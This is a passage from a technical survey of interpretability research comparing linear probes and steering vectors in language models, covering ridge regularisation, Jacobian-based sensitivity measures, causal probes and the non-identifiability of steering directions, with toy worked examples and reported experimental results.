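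To search the space between them, Sadeghi and Becker used a family of directions with one adjustable number, λ:

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the within-class covariance S dominates and the direction is close to the discriminant. As λ grows, S matters less and the direction approaches Δμ.

In the two-unit example, both units vary only through n once the concept is fixed, so every entry of S is 1. The mean difference is (2, 0), and

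(S + λI)⁻¹ Δμ ∝ (1 + λ, −1)

| λ | Direction | Probe output | Accuracy with Gaussian noise | Cosine with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | (1, −1) | c | 100% | 0.71 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2c + n | 98% | 0.89 |
| 10 | (11, −1) | 11c + 10n | 86% | 1.00 |
| very large | (1, 0) | c + n | 84% | 1 |

By λ = 1, the direction has turned about 18 of the 45 degrees towards the mean difference, and its accuracy has fallen by about two percentage points. A compromise direction can therefore probe almost as well as the best one while being considerably closer to the mean difference.

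S has no inverse in this example because the states within a class all lie on a line. In practice, S usually has no inverse because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and researchers have too few labelled examples to estimate the variation in all of them. When S has no inverse, the family approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside the variation seen within the classes as λ approaches zero. That part is (1, −1) in the two-unit example, but in a real model it may partly reflect which examples were in the sample, so a moderate λ can give a better probe.

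Hidden states differ in scale between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-unit example, τ is 1. In their experiments, it was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

### Where reading and steering work best

They ran the comparison on three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The two main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and for sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". As described earlier, they held the side effect on neutral sentences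 fixed.

In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC on new examples was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best at much larger values of λ, from 10τ to 316τ.

The table gives the range of λ, in units of τ, over which each measure was within one standard error of its best value. "Effect at τ" is the steering effect at λ = τ divided by the effect of the mean difference. The last three columns come from a control experiment with matched texts.

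| Concept | Model | Best reading | Best steering | Effect at τ | Best reading, matched | Best steering, matched | Effect at τ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 1–3 | 100–316 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 1–3 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.3–1 | 3–10 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 32 | 100–316 | 0.22 |
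| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 3–10 | 32–316 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 3 | 10 to mean difference | 0.54 |

The results for truthfulness fit the distinction between filters and patterns. The direction at λ = τ was at or near the best for reading truthfulness, but it had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect when used to change it. No direction in the family was clearly better than the mean difference for changing it.

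The sentiment result is weaker. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. The best steering direction lay between the two and had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference on new reviews. The probe was therefore a reasonable direction for editing sentiment, though not the best one.

Part of this may have come from using different texts for probing and steering. The sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the advantage of an intermediate direction over the mean difference disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect at λ = τ also fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's. In Llama, however, the best probe moved to λ = 32τ, much closer to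 the mean difference, so the fall at τ overstates how badly that probe would steer. The control also shortened the text used to estimate the directions, so it is hard to attribute the whole change to matching the texts.

The best directions for reading and steering still differed in all six matched comparisons. But the mean difference wasn't always a good edit. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds, and the direction at λ = τ then had 1.3 times as much effect as the mean difference. So the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but not always at the mean difference itself.

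A sweep over ten depths gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the order was the same in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases, which the test allowed, and were fully separate in the other 55. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, although three models and two concepts are still a small sample.

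The pattern was less clear for a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" was meant to make the model say it didn't know. On questions where the model had given inconsistent wrong answers, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of "don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the two directions differed clearly only in Llama.

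### How much of the gap is a matter of angle?

A simple model explains much of the steering curve. Suppose that an edit works only through its component along Δμ. At a fixed side effect, the effect of w_λ relative to the mean difference should then be

(strength allowed for w_λ / strength allowed for Δμ) × cosine between w_λ and Δμ

At the probe end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of each push was in directions that, on this assumption, have no effect on the concept. The side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. In the six cases, the predicted curve correlated with the measured one at 0.91 to 1.00.

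But the assumption can't be entirely right. For sentiment, the direction at 100τ had 1.29 times the effect of the mean difference in Llama and 1.51 times in Qwen. The predicted ratios were only 1.12 and 1.19, so the component at right angles to the mean difference must have contributed some of the effect.

The prediction was too low throughout in Gemma, possibly because of the mean difference itself. The mean difference was a nearly useless probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still changed the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that much of its length lies along directions that neither help detect the concept nor help change it. This would lower its cosine with every other direction without making those directions less effective as edits.

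The experiment also has limits that affect how widely it applies. The family of directions is defined by a formula, and a logistic probe trained on a small, separable dataset may find a direction outside it. The truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Finally, a change in an answer's log-probability need not change which answer the model gives.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

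Yao and colleagues point out that probes and differences between states follow different rules under a change of coordinates, which also matters when we move directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. A steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B, where M maps A to B. A probe w from A becomes Nᵀw in B, where N maps B back to A.

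Transferring a direction by the wrong rule sometimes made it work much less well. Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences when transferred by the rule for edits, but almost no effect when transferred by the rule for probes. Probes transferred into Gemma by the rule for edits kept less than a fifth of their performance above chance.

With the right rules, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, this share was lower than the probe's. One reading is that the directions for detecting a concept are more similar across models than the directions for changing it.

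That reading needs some caution, because AUROC changes little near its maximum and can hide real losses. The probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes, and by that measure they did better than the edits in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, so they may have caused some of the steering loss. The 12 comparisons reuse the same three models, and nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

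### When the weights are mostly noise

The quiet directions discussed so far are useful to the probe. It is worse when they have no real connection with the concept, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that ordinary least-squares regression can put most of its weight on such directions.

Let z be the state's value along a principal direction v, with standard deviation σ_v, and let σ_y be the standard deviation of the label. Suppose the two are unrelated. In a sample of n examples their covariance will still not be exactly zero. It is an average of n random products, so its typical size is σ_v σ_y / √n. The regression divides this by the variance σ_v², which gives

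typical weight on v = σ_y / (σ_v √n)

As σ_v shrinks towards zero, this weight grows without limit.

For example, suppose we train a probe on 10,000 examples and the label has a standard deviation of 1. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a true covariance of 1 with the label gets a weight of 1/4. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 typically gets a weight of 10, 40 times as large. This barely affects the probe's accuracy, because the unrelated direction varies so little that it shifts the predictions by only about 0.01. But if we use the weight vector as an edit, nearly all of the edit will be along the unrelated direction.

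Ridge regression limits the problem by adding a penalty λw² to the squared error. Along one direction, the quantity to minimise is the sum of (wz − y)² over the examples, plus λw². Setting its derivative to zero gives

w = covariance / (σ_v² + λ/n)

The divisor can no longer fall below λ/n. In the example, setting λ = 100 lowers the genuine weight only from 0.250 to 0.249, but lowers the unrelated one from 10 to about 0.001.

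For a two-valued concept, a ridge probe fitted to the label belongs to the family of directions that runs from the probe to the mean difference, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the mean difference. This is because the covariance with the label is proportional to Δμ, and Σ differs from S only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, which changes the length of the solution but not its direction. The penalty can help an edit by suppressing weights that come from chance and by undoing some of the noise cancellation that was useful for reading.

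### Two tests of ridge regression

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a toy transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The toy model predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probabilities of those hidden states given the symbols so far, and the probes read these probabilities from the network. An edit then changes the network's internal state to represent different probabilities, for which the correct prediction is known exactly.

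In Llama-2-7B, the probes read a person's year of birth from the layer 8 hidden state at the end of the name. The sample contained 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The edit replaced the hidden state's component along one direction with the corresponding component from a second person's hidden state. If the direction carries the birth year, the model's predicted decade should change to the second person's.

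In both cases the intervention loss is the mean squared error between the model's output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced. The baseline for comparison is DAS, which trains directly on this loss. Success on this measure may not show that the model normally uses a direction.

| Model | Direction | Reading error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
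|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Plain regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The plain probe had the lowest reading error in both models but was useless for editing. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe roughly halved that loss and came close to the DAS direction, even though edits were used only to choose its λ. The DAS direction was much worse than the other two at reading birth years.

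Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, but not in the toy model. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, the plain probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.27. In the toy model, the plain probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, yet edits along its direction had no effect.

The data for the main toy result included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't explain it. About 92% of the plain probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues leave open why that direction had any covariance with the target, but the variance is so small that rounding error seems a possible source. Dividing by such a small variance would inflate the covariance in the same way, whatever its source.

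The contrast between the probes may look starker than it otherwise would because the edits were not equally strong. In Llama, the standard deviation along the plain probe's direction was about 0.14, compared with 2.0 for ridge, so a typical swap moved the state only about a fourteenth as far. The toy edits were the smallest changes that would make the probe's output match the new probabilities, and these changes are tiny when the probe puts enormous weights on a direction along which the state varies little. The experiments therefore show that normal variation along the plain probe's direction has almost no effect on the model's output. They don't show what a push of equal strength would do, which is the kind of comparison Sadeghi and Becker made.

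A search in Llama provides some further evidence that the heavily weighted directions are inactive. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest probe weights, and found none that had much effect. Those 100 held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, however, so the search didn't cover the whole probe.

### What regularisation can and cannot fix

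The argument about noisy weights gives a reason to distrust plain regression but, as Emneby and colleagues say explicitly, it doesn't show that ridge regression will find directions the network uses. In the one language model they tested, even the best ridge direction left about half of the original intervention loss. Their theory covers regression on continuous quantities, but most probes in practice are logistic classifiers.

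Stronger regularisation also helps only up to a point. In both models, the intervention loss fell as λ increased, then rose again. One can't simply choose the direction along which the states vary most, either. The best ridge direction in Llama had little overlap with the top principal direction, whose variance of 25,570 was thousands of times its own.

We still have to choose λ, usually by taking the value that gives the most accurate probe on validation data. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for logistic probes meant for steering. On six models and six datasets, its probes were on average 7.15 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference across layers. Tuning λ also made the directions more stable when a fifth of the training examples were dropped, raising the median similarity between retrained probes from 0.81 to 0.90. On average, the mean difference was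 even more stable.

Accuracy and stability are useful in a probe, but neither measures an edit's effect. In the truthfulness experiments, choosing the penalty λ by accuracy would have selected a direction near τ, which had much less effect than the mean difference in all three models on the main texts. Emneby and colleagues instead recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose edits work best. This is sensible, but it requires running the edits whose success the probe was supposed to predict.

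## Which directions does the rest of the network respond to?

Two networks can have identical hidden states at some layer and still respond differently to the same edit, because the edit's effect depends on what the later layers do with the state.

### Three networks with the same hidden states

In the two-unit example, the state is (c + n, n). Suppose the later layers output a weighted sum of the two units. The table shows how much a step of length 1 changes this output for three possible sets of weights.

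| Weights of the later layers | Output on ordinary inputs | Step along the mean difference, (1, 0) | Step along the probe direction, (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | c | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | c + n | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | c + 2n | 1 | 0 |

All three networks have the same probe, mean difference and covariance matrix, since these depend only on the states. But the probe direction is the stronger edit in the first network, the weaker one in the second, and has no effect in the third. We therefore can't determine which network we have from any statistic of the states.

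The mean difference works equally well in all three networks because, when the later layers are linear, adding it changes the output by exactly the gap between the average outputs with and without the concept, which is 2 in each. This may partly explain why the mean difference is often a safer edit than a probe direction, although the later layers of a real model aren't linear.

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research draw the same distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. One of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². The output weights combine the ten activations into one number, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the output. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the activations would probably not single out that direction. A researcher could find it from the output weights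 here, but that is much harder in a large model, where thousands of such computations may share the same neurons.

### The Jacobian

In a real network, the Jacobian takes the place of the weights in the table. It is a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as unit j of the hidden state changes. A small step v in the hidden state changes the outputs by approximately Jv. In the three small networks, J consists of the weights and is the same for every input. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so J differs from text to text, and the approximation gets worse as the step grows.

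A language model has one output, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, so J can have more than 100,000 rows, and researchers rarely compute all of it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can find the slopes of any one output quantity with respect to every unit of the state in a single backward pass.

### Three factors in the effect of a small edit

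The network's last step is the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities p, with p_i proportional to exp(z_i). In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) use this step to work out what limits an edit. They measure a concept by P, the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

Differentiating the softmax gives

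Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − m), where m = p₁Δz₁ + p₂Δz₂ + …

A token's probability therefore rises only if its logit rises by more than the average m, in which likelier tokens count for more. Let r_i be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

ΔP ≈ sum of r_i p_i (Δz_i − m)

This is the covariance between r and Δz when we draw tokens at random with probabilities p. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, and Δz is approximately Jv, so

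ΔP ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × correlation of r and Jv

Shafran and Geva call these three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how unevenly the step changes the logits. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is largest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is positive when the step raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

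For example, suppose that the vocabulary is "cannot", "can" and "will", and that only "cannot" expresses the concept.

| Probabilities | Change in logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.010 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | 0 |
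| 0.01, 0.6, 0.39 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the third row, every logit rises by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The first and last rows have the same change in logits, but the probability of "cannot" changes about sixteen times less when it starts at 0.01.

This last result depends on measuring probability. If we measure log-odds instead, we divide a small change in P by P(1 − P), which gives 0.1 in both rows. Low responsiveness therefore means that a push of that size will hardly change what the model writes, though the later layers may still have responded to the edit.

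### The factors in four language models

Shafran and Geva tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 sentence openings with text that expressed the concept. It also wrote a neutral completion for each opening. They used these texts to compute the mean differences and train the logistic probes at five depths in each model. A token counted as expressing a concept if it appeared in the concept's training texts and never in the neutral ones. This definition is loose because an ordinary word could qualify just by not appearing in a few hundred neutral sentences.

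They summarise the sensitivity of the later layers in one matrix,

G = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared capacity of a direction v is vᵀGv. The same matrix predicts how much an edit of strength a disturbs the next-word predictions as a whole. Their KL divergence from the unedited predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about ½a²vᵀGv. This prediction closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions at 14 strengths.

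Sensitivity turned out to be concentrated in few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of G, which are the squared capacities along its principal directions, then the effective number of directions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals k when k directions share the sensitivity equally and the rest have none. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones.

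The network may still respond to the other directions. If one direction had an eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred others had eigenvalues of 1, the effective number would be about 4, even though the hundred weaker directions would account for half of the total sensitivity. The effective number also applies to only one text at a time, and the sensitive directions change from text to text.

The mean difference had 90% more capacity than a random direction of the same length, and the probe had 38% more. Both are probably far below the maximum, because sensitivity is so concentrated that the most sensitive direction in a typical text should have at least nine times the capacity of a random one. Much of each vector's length therefore seems to lie along directions that hardly affect the output.

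To test the three factors together, Shafran and Geva took 16,000 passages of web text and added each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight positions. They measured the change in P at the final position. They labelled each factor high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. When all three were low, the effect was essentially zero.

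The formula is exact for very small steps, so the factors were expected to matter. The experiment showed that the pattern also holds at the steering strengths people use. Failures of a single factor were common, with between 26% and 31% of the retained cases having exactly one low factor. The product of the factors was also useful for choosing where to steer. Steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect gave steering scores 44% higher on average than steering a random quarter.

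Edits also mostly redistributed probability among tokens that were already plausible. At strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary before the edit. This was true of both random directions and mean differences. The top 2.5% still includes many possible next tokens, about 3,200 in Llama's vocabulary.

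### The same direction in different texts

How well a fixed direction is aligned can vary between positions in the same prompt. In one example, Shafran and Geva use the mean difference for green as the edit on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The edit at "green" had 3.2 times the first-order effect of the edit at the final position on the probability that the model would answer "green".

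They also calculated, separately for each text, the direction that best promotes a concept for a given disturbance to the output:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ JᵀFr

In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts were nearly orthogonal. In most of the models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. Very different vectors can have the same effect, so directions from one text were also tested in another. In early layers, a direction from the other text had less than a tenth of the alignment of the text's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40% as much.

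The best edit clearly depends on the text, but this test may make shared directions look worse than they are. Each v* was fitted to a single text. Because the formula divides by sensitivity, it can put a large weight on a direction that barely matters in that text but matters more in another. A mean difference may not have this problem, because it averages over many texts.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature across many texts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how all the logits changed. With each of three types of autoencoder, few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features linked to a city's country had more regular effects than features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, but even their effects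 usually spanned several directions. The model may still use a feature whose effects are irregular, because a feature that helps with copying ought to promote a different word in each text.

### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

A probe can use low-variance directions to cancel noise, but many of these may have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva exclude directions with little effect before training their causal probes. For each concept and layer, they average G over the training texts, counting effects on the current prediction and up to seven later ones, and keep the 128 most sensitive directions of the averaged matrix. They then train a logistic probe, projecting its weights back into the subspace spanned by those directions after every training step.

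In the two-unit example, each of the three networks responds to only one direction, given by its own weights, so the restricted probe has to point in that direction.

| Weights of the later layers | Restricted probe | Its accuracy with Gaussian noise | Effect of a unit step along it | Effect of a unit step along the ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 100% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
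| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 69% | 1.41 | 0 |

In the third network, the restriction costs 31 percentage points of accuracy and turns a useless edit into the most effective one available.

The loss of accuracy was much smaller in the language models. Median accuracy at detecting the concept was 90.4% for causal probes and 93.8% for ordinary ones. Another language model rated the steered text for fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept. Causal probes improved the combined score by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, mostly because the text expressed the concept more clearly.

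This is good evidence that insensitive directions made the ordinary probes perform worse, because the restriction was the only difference between the two kinds of probe. Regularisation also steers a probe away from some directions, but it selects them by how little the states vary along them, whereas this method uses how little the later layers respond to them. The practical case for causal probes is weaker, because they often steered about as well as the mean difference, which doesn't require a Jacobian.

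### Why many vectors can have the same effect

If u is in the null space of J, then Ju = 0 and J(v + u) = Jv, so adding u to an edit v does not change the edit's effect on the output to first order. In the network with weights (1, 1), the null space is the line along (1, −1), which is the probe direction. The edits (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) differ only by multiples of that vector, so each raises the output by 2. The edit (0, 2) changes only the second unit, which contains no information about the concept.

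In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument to prove that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that even if we knew everything a vector does to the output, we couldn't tell which vector it was.

The proof applies to small steps and requires the Jacobian J to have a null space. A language model has many more logits than hidden dimensions, so J may have no exact null space, only many directions with small effects. For two vectors to have the same effect on every text, they must differ by a direction that has no effect on any text. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change with the text, so there are probably fewer interchangeable vectors than we would calculate from the Jacobian for any one text.

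Venkatesh and Kurapath then tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered with the mean difference v, and again with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the generated text for the trait. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by convention.

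However, in a separate test that matched the added vectors' length to v's, they moved Qwen's logits a distance of 41 to 118, depending on the trait, while steering with v moved them 44 to 113. In Llama, the ranges were 62 to 121 for the added vectors and 88 to 206 for v. The paper presents these shifts as small because replacing v with a random vector changed the logits more. In Qwen, adding a vector changed the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v did. But replacing a vector with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the state √2 times as far as adding the second vector, so we would expect a ratio of 0.71 even if the logits were equally sensitive in every direction.

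The random vectors changed the output but not the trait. In Shafran and Geva's terms, they had capacity but little alignment.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the direction along which the states varied most, and the trait scores again differed little from those for v. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.54. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary and similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from the variation of the states, not from J. They list as a limitation that they didn't verify that the two agree, and the three small networks show that the two can differ.

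Even without a null space, an edit's success isn't enough to justify calling its vector the concept direction. To first order, an edit's effect on the concept depends only on its component along the gradient q = JᵀFr. Every vector v with the same value of q·v has the same effect on the concept, which leaves 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions free.

We need a further requirement to single out one vector, and the vector we get depends on which requirement we choose. The shortest edit with a given effect points along q, while the edit that matches how the states differ on average is the mean difference.

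We might instead want to disturb the rest of the output as little as possible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derived the matrix G independently and used it for this purpose. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) had already applied similar geometry to steering at the output layer, but left intermediate layers to future work. Wang and colleagues take q to be the gradient of a concept score and look for the edit that changes the score by ρ with the smallest ½vᵀGv. The solution is

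v = ρ G⁺q / (q·G⁺q)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a version of the inverse that still exists when G has a null space. In that case there are many equally good solutions, and the formula gives the shortest.

Suppose a network with two units has two outputs, x1 and x1 + x2, and we want to change only the first. Adding (1, 0) raises both outputs by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. So the probe direction from the two-unit example can be the best edit, but for a reason unrelated to noise in the states.

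Wang and colleagues tested the method on three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs". They compared it with existing steering methods at strengths that changed the verb form equally. The method's KL divergence for unrelated words was lower by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. The method recalculates its direction for each text, so it doesn't provide a single concept direction either.

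### What observational scores leave out

So far we have used only the states to tell the three small networks apart. If we also recorded their outputs, we could recover the weights by regressing the output on the two units. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recorded states and outputs don't, in general, determine an edit's effect.

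To see why, suppose that the noise n is always zero, so that every state is (c, 0). Later layers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give the same output on every ordinary input, but a unit step along the second unit changes the output by 0 in the first network and by 5 in the second. More generally, we can add to a network's response any linear function that is zero on all the observed states. This won't change any correlation, probe weight or significance test, but an edit that moves the state outside the observed range of variation can then have an effect of any size or sign. This limits what we can infer from the records, but anyone who has the model can calculate its gradients.

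Guo and colleagues use those gradients to explain how a probe goes wrong. They compare two numbers. The probe-implied change is the change in output that a regression predicts for the average edit. The attribution is the edit's actual first-order effect, which is the average over texts of Δ(h)·∇F(h), where Δ(h) is the edit, F is the output and ∇F is its gradient. Their theorem is

probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

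We can go from the first number to the second in three steps, and each step produces one of the terms.

We first replace the regression slope with the average of the network's local slopes. The difference between the two is the Stein residual. For example, if x is either +1 or −1 and the network computes x³, a regression across inputs finds a slope of 1, but the local slope is 3 at both points. The Stein residual is zero if the network is linear or if the states have a Gaussian distribution.

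Next, we get the omitted-variable term by replacing the pattern of activity that normally accompanies the probe's score with the change the edit makes. In Guo and colleagues' example, two units always have equal values, the output depends only on the second, and the probe uses only the first. Based on the probe, raising the first unit by 1 should raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0 because the edit doesn't change the second unit.

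Lastly, we replace the product of the average edit and the average gradient with the average of each text's edit times its gradient. This adds the edit-gradient covariance, which is zero for steering, since the edit is the same for every text, but can be large when we remove a feature. Suppose a feature has strength 10 in one text out of ten and 0 in the others, and the output depends on it, with a slope of 1, only in that one text. Removing the feature lowers the average output by 1. But the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a fall of only 0.1.

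Their main experiment used sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including capitals, languages and simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For steering along features selected by a statistical importance test, the median size of the attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each comparable in size to the coefficient.

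The gradient attribution matched the measured effect of small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected of a gradient. In the harder test of removing whole features, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. About a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a real attribution but almost no probe-implied change, nearly always because the probe used only the final token and the features were never active there. Averaging over all positions mostly fixed this, but the probes still overstated the effects.

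The gradient was also better than the probe coefficient at identifying the feature with the largest steering effect. In 28 comparisons among candidate features, the gradient identified it 16 times and the probe coefficient once. These edits were as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most features, so the gradient can't replace running edits that strong.

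## When an edit vector is split, which part carries the effect?

A steering vector that works usually lies only partly along a concept direction. We can split the vector into a part along the concept direction and a remainder, run the model with each part separately, and measure how much of the effect each produces. The result depends on the later layers as well as on the split.

### Adding up the parts

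Recall that a small edit v changes the output by about g·v, where g is the output's gradient. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses this approximation to explain why steering one feature also disturbs others in later layers. If we split the edit into a concept part v_c and a remainder v_r, then

g·v = g·v_c + g·v_r

so, to first order, the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole edit.

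In the two-unit example, the probe direction is (1, −1), and the edit (1, 0) points along the mean difference. The edit's projection onto the probe direction is the concept part, (0.5, −0.5), and the orthogonal remainder is (0.5, 0.5).

| Weights of the later layers | Effect of the whole edit | Effect of the concept part | Effect of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
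| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The edit, the split and the total effect are the same in every row, but in the first three rows the remainder carries none, half and all of the effect, respectively. The two parts are equally long, so their lengths don't help us predict how much of the effect each one carries. In the last row the concept part reduces the total effect, so removing it would make the edit stronger.

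The shares also depend on how we split the edit. If we use the mean difference as the concept direction, the edit lies entirely along it, so the concept part carries the whole effect in all four networks. The oblique split that LEACE uses gives the same result. So a claim that some percentage of an effect comes from "the concept direction" means little unless we know which direction and which kind of projection were used.

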